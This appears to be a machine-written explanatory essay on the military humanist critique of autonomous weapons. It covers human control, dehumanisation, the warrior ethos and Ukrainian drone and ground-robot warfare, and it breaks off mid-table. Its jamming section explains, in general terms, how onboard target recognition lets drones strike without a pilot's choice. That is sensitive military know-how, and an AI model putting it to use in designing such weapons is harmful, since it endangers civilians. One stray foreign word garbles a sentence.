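# The military humanist critique of autonomous weapons: human control, dehumanisation and the warrior ethos

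## What the critics object to, and the terms of the debate

The military humanist critique of autonomous weapons is a set of objections to machines that select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The central question is what is lost when a machine rather than a soldier decides whom to kill. Some critics say that civilians lose the protection of human judgement, or that commanders lose control of the violence they begin. Others are concerned about the dignity of the person under attack and the character of the soldier, who no longer has to make the decision or live with it. Advocates of autonomy reply that machines may wrongly kill fewer people than frightened, tired and angry soldiers do.

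Autonomous weapons mostly did not exist yet when *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) surveyed the debate, but that has changed. According to *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026), a Ukrainian drone maker disclosed in June 2026 that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

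"Military humanism" is a descriptive label for the view behind the objections, which is that people must stay at the centre of the decision to kill, for the sake of judgement, the people targeted and the soldier's own character. The critics do not use the term for themselves, and nobody is known to have coined it in this sense. The closest usage is in a 2024 competition essay on The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army. The essay uses the word "humanism" alone, to mean a belief in the worth, dignity and moral agency of each individual, and concludes that soldiers must oversee autonomous systems.

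The phrase "military humanism" already had another meaning, which concerned whether a war is humanitarian rather than whether a person or a machine picks its targets. In *The New Military Humanism* (1999), the linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky used it for the humanitarian justification of the Kosovo war, which he suspected of serving the interests of the powerful. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson later applied it to drone warfare in Waziristan, in an article described in the Elliott School of International Affairs' *Professor Hugh Gusterson Featured in Current Anthropology* (2019).

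### Weapons, loops and teams

The US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon in 2012 as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), based on autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

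To "select" a target here means only to match it to a signature, a technical description that the user gives the weapon along with an area and a period of operation. The weapon attacks whatever matches. A gunner who orders immediate fire on an armoured vehicle at a street corner knows which vehicle will be attacked, where and when. The user of an autonomous weapon knows only that vehicles matching the signature will be attacked somewhere in that area over the next minutes or hours.

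Soldiers and lawyers describe the human role by its position relative to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. Horowitz supplies a plain example of each position:

- Human in the loop: a person must approve each attack. A fighter pilot picks out an aircraft on long-range radar and launches an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that then guides itself to that target.
- Human on the loop: a person can stop an attack but need not approve it. Warships carry close-in guns with an automatic mode, in which a computer fires at incoming missiles while an operator holds an override switch.
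- Human out of the loop: a person does neither. The Israeli Harpy, a missile that circles over an area, detects a certain type of radar and destroys it.

The boundaries are less clear than the list implies. If a homing torpedo or missile "selects" its target, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. The Pentagon's law of war manual describes landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

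Two further terms describe people and machines working together. A human-machine team consists of people and partly autonomous machines that share a mission's tasks. On a patrol, for example, drones might scout ahead while the soldiers keep the authority to fire. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, calls such teamwork "centaur warfighting", a pairing of machine precision with human awareness of the situation. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. One example is Israel's Lavender program, which proposed targets in Gaza. According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, its operators had only a few tens of seconds to validate each target.

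Many critics think that having a person in the loop is too crude a measure of control, because Lavender had one. They worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. They call instead for "meaningful human control", which means that a person has enough understanding, time and power to determine a weapon's use, beyond pressing a button. The ICRC says this requires a close connection between what the user intends and what a specific attack does. It lists ways to maintain that connection: supervision with the ability to switch the weapon off, predictable behaviour, and limits on the task, the type of target, the surroundings, the duration and the area.

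### Four objections

The oldest objection concerns the limits of technology. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, and to hold back when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The ICRC doubts that anyone could program a weapon to recognise an enemy combatant. That category includes civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities but excludes soldiers who are surrendering, and a person's status can change in a moment. Even if a weapon could identify lawful targets perfectly, a human may choose to spare one. An essay in The Cove describes a case from May 2023, when a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone and its operator guided him to safety. The essay supposes that an AI acting alone might have put efficiency first. That claim is untested, and the rescue also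 shows that a human can exercise mercy through a remotely operated weapon.

Critics also object that enemies will jam, blind or deceive an autonomous weapon's sensors. A weapon that attacks whatever fits a signature can be foiled or misdirected by anyone who can hide, copy or move that signature. Horowitz notes that the Harpy will destroy a radar whether it stands on a military base or on top of a school. But counter-measures are also an argument for autonomy, because a remotely operated robot depends on a radio link, and cutting the link disables the robot. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay written inside the early campaign against "killer robots", concedes that where remote control is unreliable or impractical, the campaign needs some other principle if it wants to rule out autonomous weapons altogether.

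Loss of control begins when the user of a weapon cannot say exactly when, where or why it will strike. The危险 grows when several such weapons interact, which Horowitz compares to the "flash crash" of 2010, when high-frequency trading programs sent the stock market into a sudden fall. Supervision is a weak remedy if events move faster than the supervisor can react, and according to the ICRAC essay, people on the loop have often failed to abort an attack, with deadly results. Competition makes the problem worse because, as de Roucy-Rochegonde argues, the side that stops to consult a human decision-maker puts itself at a disadvantage in a contest of speed. Critics add that nobody can properly answer for an attack that nobody controlled, a problem that philosophers call the responsibility gap.

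The fourth objection concerns the warrior ethos, the ideals by which soldiers define their profession, including courage, sacrifice, loyalty, honour and restraint. *Lethal autonomous weapons and the rise of violence without moral restraints* (2026) describes moral deskilling: soldiers acquire military virtues through repeated practice on the job, so an army that hands that practice to machines will lose the virtues over time, even if it never breaks the law. A related argument, in a tradition that de Roucy-Rochegonde traces through Albert Camus, is that soldiers' licence to kill depends on their own exposure to death. The same idea lay behind the American quarrel over a medal for drone crews.

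Distance from the enemy is not new, however. The Second Lateran Council tried to forbid the crossbow in 1139, and *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes AI as intensifying a trend that includes artillery and strategic bombing, and argues that much of the present anxiety is misplaced. Distance by itself also does not remove the burden of killing. Horowitz cites research in which drone pilots suffered post-traumatic stress at rates similar to those of pilots in the cockpit. But the drone pilots still decided whether to fire, so the finding is weak evidence about soldiers who no longer make that decision.

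### Where dehumanisation enters

The argument about dehumanisation, or treating people as less than human, concerns both the people who use autonomous weapons and the people they target. Critics object that the weapons reduce a target to a pattern of data. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, told a Geneva meeting in 2016 that people would become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, calls the same concern "digital dehumanisation" in its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*.

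This objection to autonomous weapons is unusual because it concerns the process by which they kill. Critics hold that this process would be wrong even if the victim were a lawful target who died instantly. Campaigns against poison gas, blinding lasers and landmines focused on what those weapons did to people's bodies.

Critics worry that, on the side using autonomous weapons, killing loses the human feeling that might restrain it. *Crimes of Dispassion* takes up a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that substituting technology for human labour would make lethal force more dispassionate and so increase violence. The ICRAC essay goes further and argues that there is something human even in anger, because people who feel the losses of a war can also decide that they have had enough of it.

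People also dehumanise one another without autonomous weapons, which is a difficulty for the whole critique. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told a Red Cross conference that humans in the loop arguably caused some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars, planning it in detail while the AI did exactly as they asked. If so, human involvement does not guarantee humane decisions, and the critics need to say what kind of involvement they want.

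### Which objections a better machine could answer

The ICRC divides the objections into those that rest on the limits of technology and those that hold whatever the technology can do. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) notes that the ICRC itself concedes that objections of the first kind are contingent. The limits may be temporary, and a ban justified by poor target recognition loses that justification when recognition improves. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* therefore advises campaigners to rely less on the legal duty to distinguish civilians, which is open to "technological fixes", and more on the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions.

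Better technology could answer some of the four objections more fully than others. Better sensors and software could answer much of the argument from limited technology. They could also defeat a given jammer or decoy, but the enemy will then build another, so the problem of counter-measures may never be solved. Testing and tight limits can make a weapon more predictable, which partly answers the objection about loss of control. But the user of an autonomous weapon by definition does not choose the individual target, and improving the machine does not change that. The objection from the warrior ethos grows stronger as machines improve, because a more capable weapon leaves the soldier with less to practise.

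Objections of principle are hard to prove. Sharkey (2018) critically examines the appeal to human dignity and notes that several earlier writers doubted it. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow finds that the theoretical case for autonomous weapons being evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a prohibition. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) raises the possibility that even a weapon that complied strictly with humanitarian law could clash with the law's underlying humanitarian ethos.

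### The case for autonomy

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of the opposing view. Human soldiers commit war crimes and kill civilians out of rage or revenge, or by mistake when they are tired. A machine does not tire and presumably feels nothing, so it could fire more accurately and keep strictly to the distinctions in its program. It also need not shoot first to protect itself. It can react when people are too slow, as a ship's guns must when more missiles arrive than an operator can track. It can also replace soldiers, whom their commanders have a duty to protect. Advocates compare such a weapon with the soldier or bomb that an army would otherwise use, so they do not have to claim that it would be perfect. A robot that recognises an armed man, for example, may endanger fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the roof. Conroy thinks better compliance with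 the law is technically possible if people invest in it, but worries that they are not doing so.

The ICRC replies that the duty to protect one's own troops supports remote-controlled weapons just as well, except perhaps where no human could react in time. It calls the promise of fewer civilian deaths contentious because evidence is lacking. Arkin's central claim is therefore a factual one about how soldiers and machines compare, and it has to be settled case by case.

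### Who the critics are

The critics include campaigners, lawyers, philosophers and serving officers, and they do not form one school. The first mission statement of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed only a discussion of whether machines should be allowed to decide to kill people. Its later Berlin Statement declared such decisions unacceptable and demanded that at least one person be responsible and accountable for each. The ICRAC essay explains that its author wanted "machines shall not decide to kill" as a new principle because existing law did not clearly contain one. It acknowledges that humans also sometimes fail to distinguish civilians, and that technical shortcomings, if they were the real concern, would call for regulation rather than a ban. The essay would still exempt defensive guns that protect people from incoming missiles. In 2013 a coalition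 of human rights organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty.

The Red Cross is more guarded than the campaigners. In its formal position of May 2021, it called for internationally agreed limits, which common policy standards and good practice guidance could complement (ICRC, 2021). Its strongest ethical concern is about weapons that target people directly. Officers tend to ask instead how to use the machines without giving up their own role. The Australian essay accepts drones and AI as tools, and Alexander, a lieutenant commander in the US Navy, is concerned with the moral position of the people in a human-machine team. Ferguson (2025) does not dismiss more sophisticated unmanned weapons as futile, but tests predictions of "post-human warfare" against fear, honour and interest, the motives for war that Thucydides recorded.

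Scholars disagree about what the critics have in common. The legal scholar Heller (2023) traces nearly all their arguments to the claim that killer robots are unacceptable because they are not human, while *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) denies that the critics depend on an idealised view of human soldiers.

In November 2026 a UN arms conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

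## Judgement in close combat: a mistaken engagement in Afghanistan and a robot assault in Ukraine

The limits of technology are a stronger objection to autonomous weapons in some settings than in others. A missile crossing an empty sky is fairly easy to recognise, but a figure in a ruined street may be a fighter, a civilian or a soldier from one's own side. Human soldiers also misidentify people in these conditions.

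### The engagement in Khowst

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes making such an error himself. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Three platoons had gone in by night along a high ridgeline to hunt fighters in a network of camps. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, the Americans had taken several casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge.

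Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers, watching through high-powered scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to engage, and they fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

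Ramos concludes that in close combat a machine may inform the decision to kill but must not make it. He grants that AI might have changed the outcome in Khowst by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. He writes that "AI computes; it does not judge", and he does not expect more data or computing power to change that.

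His story does not obviously support his conclusion. A human with air support, good communications and elite troops made the wrong decision, so an advocate of autonomy could cite the same night as a reason to relieve exhausted people of such decisions. Such errors were not rare. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and in another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. CNA would judge safeguards by whether they reduce mistaken attacks, rather than by whether a human is in control. But its figure does not show that a machine would have done better, because it leaves out the times a soldier looked again and held fire.

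### Prediction and judgement

Ramos uses "judgement" for everything a soldier does in reading a scene and deciding how to act. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) uses the word more narrowly, dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction uses the available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a distant figure is an enemy fighter. Judgement means specifying the payoffs, such as how bad it would be to shoot the wrong person or to let a real attacker go. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this increases the demand for human judgement, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

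In these terms, Ramos made an error of prediction. He knew how bad it would be to shoot his own men, but he was wrong about who was there. Machines can help most with the prediction part of a decision, so the incident fits his concession about combining sensor feeds better than his claim that the problem is judgement.

The experience of another Ranger, Paul Scharre, is a better example of judgement in the narrow sense. Scharre, who later wrote a book on autonomous weapons, was leading a team that encountered a young girl. The Rangers had to decide whether they ought to shoot someone whom the law might have allowed them to shoot, and better sensors would not have resolved this. In a New York Times article republished by Pulse, Scharre asks how anyone could build a robot that can tell a merely lawful shot from a right one, or work out the rules for it in advance.

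Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgement:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement that people can define in advance** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | People have the advantage, as in command |

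Close combat tends to combine sparse data with difficult judgement, but the table dates from 2020 and more data is available now. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), the enemy in Ukraine can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front line. Constant surveillance may therefore move some close combat into the column with plentiful data, but it does not make the judgement easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion in *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war depends mainly on the judgement remaining difficult.

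### A threshold for opening fire

An example with invented numbers shows how prediction and judgement combine. Suppose a soldier sees a figure who is an enemy fighter with probability *p*. The penalty is 9 for wrongly shooting, 1 for wrongly holding fire, and 0 for a correct decision.

- The expected cost of shooting is 9 × (1 − *p*), because shooting is a mistake only if the figure is not a fighter.
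- The expected cost of holding fire is 1 × *p*, because holding fire is a mistake only if the figure is a fighter.

Shooting is the better choice when 9 × (1 − *p*) is less than *p*, so the soldier should fire only if *p* is above 0.9, meaning more than 90% certainty. At 85% certainty, the expected harm is 1.35 from shooting and 0.85 from holding fire, so the soldier should wait. At 95%, the figures are 0.45 and 0.95, so the soldier should fire. In general, the threshold is the harm of wrongly shooting divided by the sum of the harms of wrongly shooting and wrongly holding fire.

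A machine can estimate *p*, but a person has to choose the 9, because it expresses how much worse one mistake is than the other, which no sensor can measure. That person may be a commander, a lawyer or a programmer who picks a default setting without much thought.

The same machine might also be good enough in one place and not in another, because the probability that a flagged person is a fighter depends on the proportion of fighters among the people there. Suppose a recognition system flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On a stretch of front where nine people in ten are fighters, a flagged person is a fighter with a probability of about 99%, well above the threshold. In a town where one person in ten is a fighter, the probability is only about 68%. A human observer with the same error rates would face the same problem.

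Reports that agree can also create too much confidence. Suppose Ramos began with even odds that the enemy was at the suspected location, and each of his three reports was four times as likely if the enemy was there as if it was not. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or more than 98% certainty. But if the snipers and gunners saw enemy movement partly because the intercepts had led them to expect it, the three reports might be worth little more than one. A single report gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80% certainty, which is too low to justify firing. Software that only counted confirmations would have overstated the certainty as Ramos did, but software that traced where each report came from could have warned him.

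### Can people fix the weights in advance?

Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if people can define the conditions for an action in advance, one act of judgement can cover many cases, and decisions tend to move to the top of an organisation. They give the example of medicine, where the developers of an AI can specify a treatment beforehand if it follows directly from the diagnosis. But diabetes and depression need a doctor's judgement each time, because the right treatment varies between patients.

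A firefight can change the weights within seconds. Suppose the machine calculates an 85% probability that a figure at a window is a fighter, and the figure now seems to be aiming at soldiers caught in the open. Wrongly holding fire might then have a weight of 3 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold from 90% to 75%, so the soldiers should shoot. If families come out of a cellar beside the window, wrongly shooting might have a weight of 99. With the weight of wrongly holding fire back at 1, the threshold rises to 99%, and the soldiers should hold fire even though the probability is still 85%.

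A programmer could write both adjustments into the software, and this is a serious reply to Ramos, since fixed rules need not be crude. But the programmer would have to think of the cellar beforehand, and the software would have to detect that families had come out of it, which is another prediction that could be wrong. The enemy will also react. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem.

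A monograph from the US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement throughout the process of engaging a target, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. A commander can exercise a good deal of judgement by choosing the place, the hour and the type of target. If the weapon can attack only tanks, for twenty minutes, on an empty stretch of front, the considerations the commander weighed are unlikely to change much before the attack is over, whereas in a town they may change from one street to the next.

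The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut shows how little judgement such a choice may involve. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten drones came down on a field and killed at least two combatants. The manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described the method: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." People chose the area, and everything inside it counted as a target. Using a weapon this way makes no allowance for a soldier who tries to surrender or a civilian who wanders in.

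### What machines could recognise in 2026

In the other known case of autonomous killing, Russian drones beyond their operators' control attacked the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, writes that their developers had trained them to target fuel canisters, which had been identified near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, aged 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett calls it the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians.

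The strike is weaker evidence about machine recognition than it first appears, because by Moffett's account the drone flew to the wrong place rather than mistaking three people for a target. Even a drone with perfect recognition would have carried out the instruction to treat every fuel canister as a target. Moffett holds that this was probably a war crime. If so, the humans were at fault for giving too little weight to whoever might be standing near a petrol station.

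Ground robots seem to have been given less autonomy than drones. RAND found in April 2026 that they were mostly still under remote control, and that their autonomous functions tended to be specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions that the software had identified. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a Ukrainian unit of armed ground robots called NC13, shares Ramos's doubts. In Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report from the same month, he insists that a human must always make the final decision, and asks how anyone can be sure that an AI will distinguish friend from foe. His doubt carries some weight because he wants far more robots as quickly as possible, but it concerns reliability, and tests could remove it.

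Ramos makes the stronger claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace a human in close combat, because computers compare arrays of pixels with learned statistical patterns. This is a fair description of a simple image classifier but less apt for the general-purpose models of 2026, which can consider an image together with written rules, radio transcripts and the history of a mission, and can explain which interpretation of a scene fits best. Experiments would be needed to show whether such a model is reliable enough for the battlefield. Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia don't settle this, because nobody there measured how often the machines were right. Hardware is also a constraint, since RAND notes that even navigating a battlefield takes a great deal of processing power. Putting that power on board makes a robot more expensive and complex, while keeping it elsewhere makes the robot depend on a link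 that the enemy may jam.

### King's case against the swarms

The sociologist and war scholar Anthony King doubts autonomous weapons for reasons that have less to do with recognition. In *Robot Wars*, King (2024) responds to scholars who expect autonomous drone swarms to take over the battlefield. He argues that these scholars overestimate what the swarms can do, underestimate how much they depend on other weapon systems, and wrongly assume that autonomy will favour the attacker.

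The point about dependence is the most durable because it does not assume that machines will stay as they were in 2024. Even an excellent drone needs people to supply it, repair it, find the enemy and make use of whatever it achieves. In his later book, *AI, Automation, and War*, King (2025) expects armed forces to use AI mainly to process data at a scale and speed beyond human capacity. He thinks AI will help them plan and find targets but will not replace commanders and combatants. The book draws on 126 interviews, so it is good evidence of how armed forces have used AI over the past decade, but weaker evidence of how they will use better systems.

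King's low estimate of the swarms' abilities has proved less accurate. He published the article in March 2024, around the time of the test near Bakhmut. Ten drones killing two or more soldiers in a field is far from taking over a battlefield, but the test showed that an autonomous swarm could work.

### The position taken without infantry

On 13 April 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. This looked like a direct challenge to King. According to the text of his address, the President of Ukraine's *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (2026), the platforms were ground robots and drones, the Russians surrendered, and Ukraine used no infantry and suffered no losses.

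It does not give the place, the date, the unit, the number of prisoners or who controlled the machines. Ground robots were mostly under remote control at the time, so people were probably steering these ones. As The Decoder puts it, "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous". The assault therefore provides little evidence about whether a machine can decide whom to kill. It is better evidence about whether an attack needs soldiers on the spot.

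Even there the evidence is thin. In The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst and former security service officer, said the robots had probably captured a small, secondary position, but that a significant shift might be under way and the next position could be larger. Other experts the newspaper consulted saw Zelensky's statement as mainly a public relations move.

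Reporters have tried to work out which operation Zelensky meant, and two earlier ones partly fit. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade attacked a bunker in the Kharkiv region. According to We Are The Mighty, small attack drones and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines struck the entrance. When a second robot approached, two surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign asking to surrender. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers* reported that the brigade called this the first surrender to ground robots in history. If Zelensky meant this operation, it was nine months old when he announced it. Zinkevych told CNN about a similar capture by his unit "last summer", with a pilot controlling the machines from miles away. He said it happened without a single shot, which is hard to reconcile with the mines if he meant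 the same attack. Kottasová and her colleagues call his claim to a historic first hard to corroborate.

The other candidate is an assault north of Kharkiv in December 2025 by the Khartiia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* summarises a Wall Street Journal account based on footage supplied by Ukraine. The brigade used 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots. A Russian drone nearly destroyed one of the ground robots, which then fired its machine gun at the Russian line. Ukraine took the position, but the Journal mentioned no surrender. The brigade's spokesperson said that soldiers then went in to secure the position and found Russian bodies. People may therefore still have to occupy a position even if machines can clear it on their own.

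### Ground robots before and after April

Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told CNN that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, much like tanks without infantry. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes at least one counter-example, a Droid TW 12.7 ground robot with a heavy machine gun, which defended an intersection against repeated Russian assaults for 45 days in the summer of 2025. But drones watched the area continuously and passed targeting data to the robot's remote operator, and the Ukrainians had to recharge its battery every two days. King is right that such a machine depends on other systems, but he may have underestimated how many of them could be unmanned too.

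Robot assaults still involve people, but farther from the fighting. After a Khartiia regiment used drones and ground robots to clear a position near Kupiansk, killing about ten Russians, the unit told UNITED24 Media that dozens of its members had contributed to the operation, including planners, reconnaissance personnel, operators and mechanics. RAND likewise found that remotely operated robots do not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, although an operator survives when the robot is destroyed.

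Ukraine has quickly expanded its use of ground robots. Zelensky ordered the supply of at least 50,000 during 2026 (Kizilov, 2026, *Zelenskyy orders supply of 50,000 ground robotic systems to military in 2026*). In April, Zelensky said they had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* (UNITED24 Media) reports more than 25,000 in August alone. These totals include supply runs and evacuations of the wounded as well as combat, so they do not measure how often robots fight. Zelensky's remark that each mission saved a life also overstates the benefit, since not every soldier sent on such a task would have died.

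Attacks have become more ambitious. Lisunova's *Washington should pay attention to Ukraine's new robotic counteroffensive* (2026) describes heavy drones that carry ground robots 15 to 20 kilometres behind Russian lines, where the robots destroy supplies, attack dugouts and sometimes take prisoners. In August 2026 an NC13 robot blew up a bunker with Russian infantry inside. Militarnyi's *Ground Drone from 3rd Assault Brigade Destroyed Bunker with Russian Infantry Inside* (2026) reports that a drone overhead then filmed a survivor trying to crawl out of the rubble. He might have been too badly wounded to fight, in which case the law would have protected him. A person watching the video could reconsider attacking him, but an autonomous weapon would need a rule for this situation and the ability to recognise it.

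The Russians have adapted as well. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026), a Khartiia robot commander said that machines which once lasted 12 to 15 missions were surviving three or four near Kupiansk because of attack drones and mines.

In early November 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps reportedly sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman, in Donetsk region. According to the Russian account in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, two had automatic grenade launchers, eighteen carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight were loaded with explosives to detonate at the Russian line. Operators controlled the vehicles remotely, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), a Russian-language report by a Ukrainian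 news channel. Russian sources claimed to have repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won but expects this to matter little, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of such ground robots and a later attack may succeed.

The failure near Lyman and the robot that held an intersection for 45 days both fit King's doubt that robots favour the attacker. People were operating the machines in both cases, so neither tests autonomy. The French army may provide a closer test when it forms its first robotic combat unit, planned for the summer of 2027. According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, the unit will have about fifteen ground robots and sixty aerial drones, able to carry out missions with complete autonomy.

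## Jamming and deception: drones in Ukraine that choose their own targets

Operators steer most of Ukraine's ground robots remotely, which works only if the enemy does not interfere with the connection. The counter-measures objection starts from this kind of interference. The objection is that an enemy will jam, blind or deceive an autonomous weapon, so its test results will not hold in combat. Targets on a test range stand in the open and nobody fights back, whereas a wartime enemy examines the wreckage of each new weapon and changes whatever the weapon's sensors rely on.

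Weapons in Ukraine have often become less effective this way. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) estimated that Ukraine was at one stage losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every ten kilometres of front, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. Russia had the same trouble in the autumn of 2024, when the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that the share of Russian long-range drones lost to Ukrainian jamming had risen to 45%, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. That count included cheap decoys. The success rate of the FP-1 drone, one of Ukraine's main long-range weapons, fell steeply over a long period before Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* noted signs of a recovery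 in June 2026.

Counter-measures can lose effectiveness too. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russia modernised its bombs and made them much more accurate during 2026. The history therefore supports a narrower claim than the objection makes. Any figure for a weapon's performance goes out of date quickly, because performance can improve or decline. Most of these weapons also depended on a pilot's radio link or on satellite navigation. An advocate of autonomy can cite their losses as a reason to build weapons that need neither.

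### How jamming cuts the link

A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera and sending commands back by radio. A jammer transmits strong radio noise on the same frequencies, which blocks the commands or the video. The link often fails as the drone nears its target, because jammers tend to be close to the things they protect. Jamming can also block satellite navigation signals, so the drone cannot determine its position.

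Onboard guidance moves part of the pilot's work into the drone. A small computer runs recognition software on the camera's video and marks shapes that resemble vehicles or other targets. The pilot picks one, and the software tracks it from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, the software steers alone for the final 100 to 1,000 metres. To navigate longer stretches, a drone can compare the ground below with stored pictures of the terrain.

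A developer needs little extra equipment to remove the pilot's choice of target. The software already marks possible targets, so the developer can make the drone an autonomous weapon by setting it to attack the best match without waiting for a person to choose.

Jamming is a main reason for automating drones, but there are others. Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian drone operators, according to RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, and a drone that needs no operator in flight gives them fewer people to find. Ukraine also has far fewer soldiers than Russia. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and arms makers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. The study calls the removal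 of soldiers from direct combat "an existential necessity" for Ukraine's armed forces. Onboard guidance also makes drones easier to fly, and new operators can learn the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day.

### What onboard guidance adds

An example with invented numbers shows why the pressure is so strong. Suppose a drone's link survives to the end of the attack 30% of the time, and the pilot then hits the target 80% of the time. If the link fails, a drone without onboard guidance hits only 5% of the time, by luck, while one with onboard guidance hits 60% of the time.

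- Without onboard guidance, overall success is (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.275, or 27.5%.
- With onboard guidance, it is (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.70 × 0.60) = 0.66, or 66%.

The benefit of onboard guidance depends on how heavy the jamming is. If the link survived 95% of the time, onboard guidance would raise the success rate only from about 76% to 79%, which might not justify its cost. An army that jams its enemy's drones heavily therefore gives that enemy a reason to build drones that fly without a pilot.

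The calculation does not yet account for who chooses the target. A link can fail before the pilot has found anything to attack, or in the last few hundred metres, after the pilot has picked a vehicle. Suppose that of every 100 flights, 20 lose the link early and 50 lose it late. Guidance that can only steer the drone to a target the pilot has already chosen helps with the 50 but not with the 20. This design can be compared with a drone that never has a link and a drone on a cable whose link survives 90% of the time.

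| Design | Who chooses the target | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link, no onboard guidance | A person | 27.5% |
| Radio link, guidance that follows the pilot's choice | A person | 55% |
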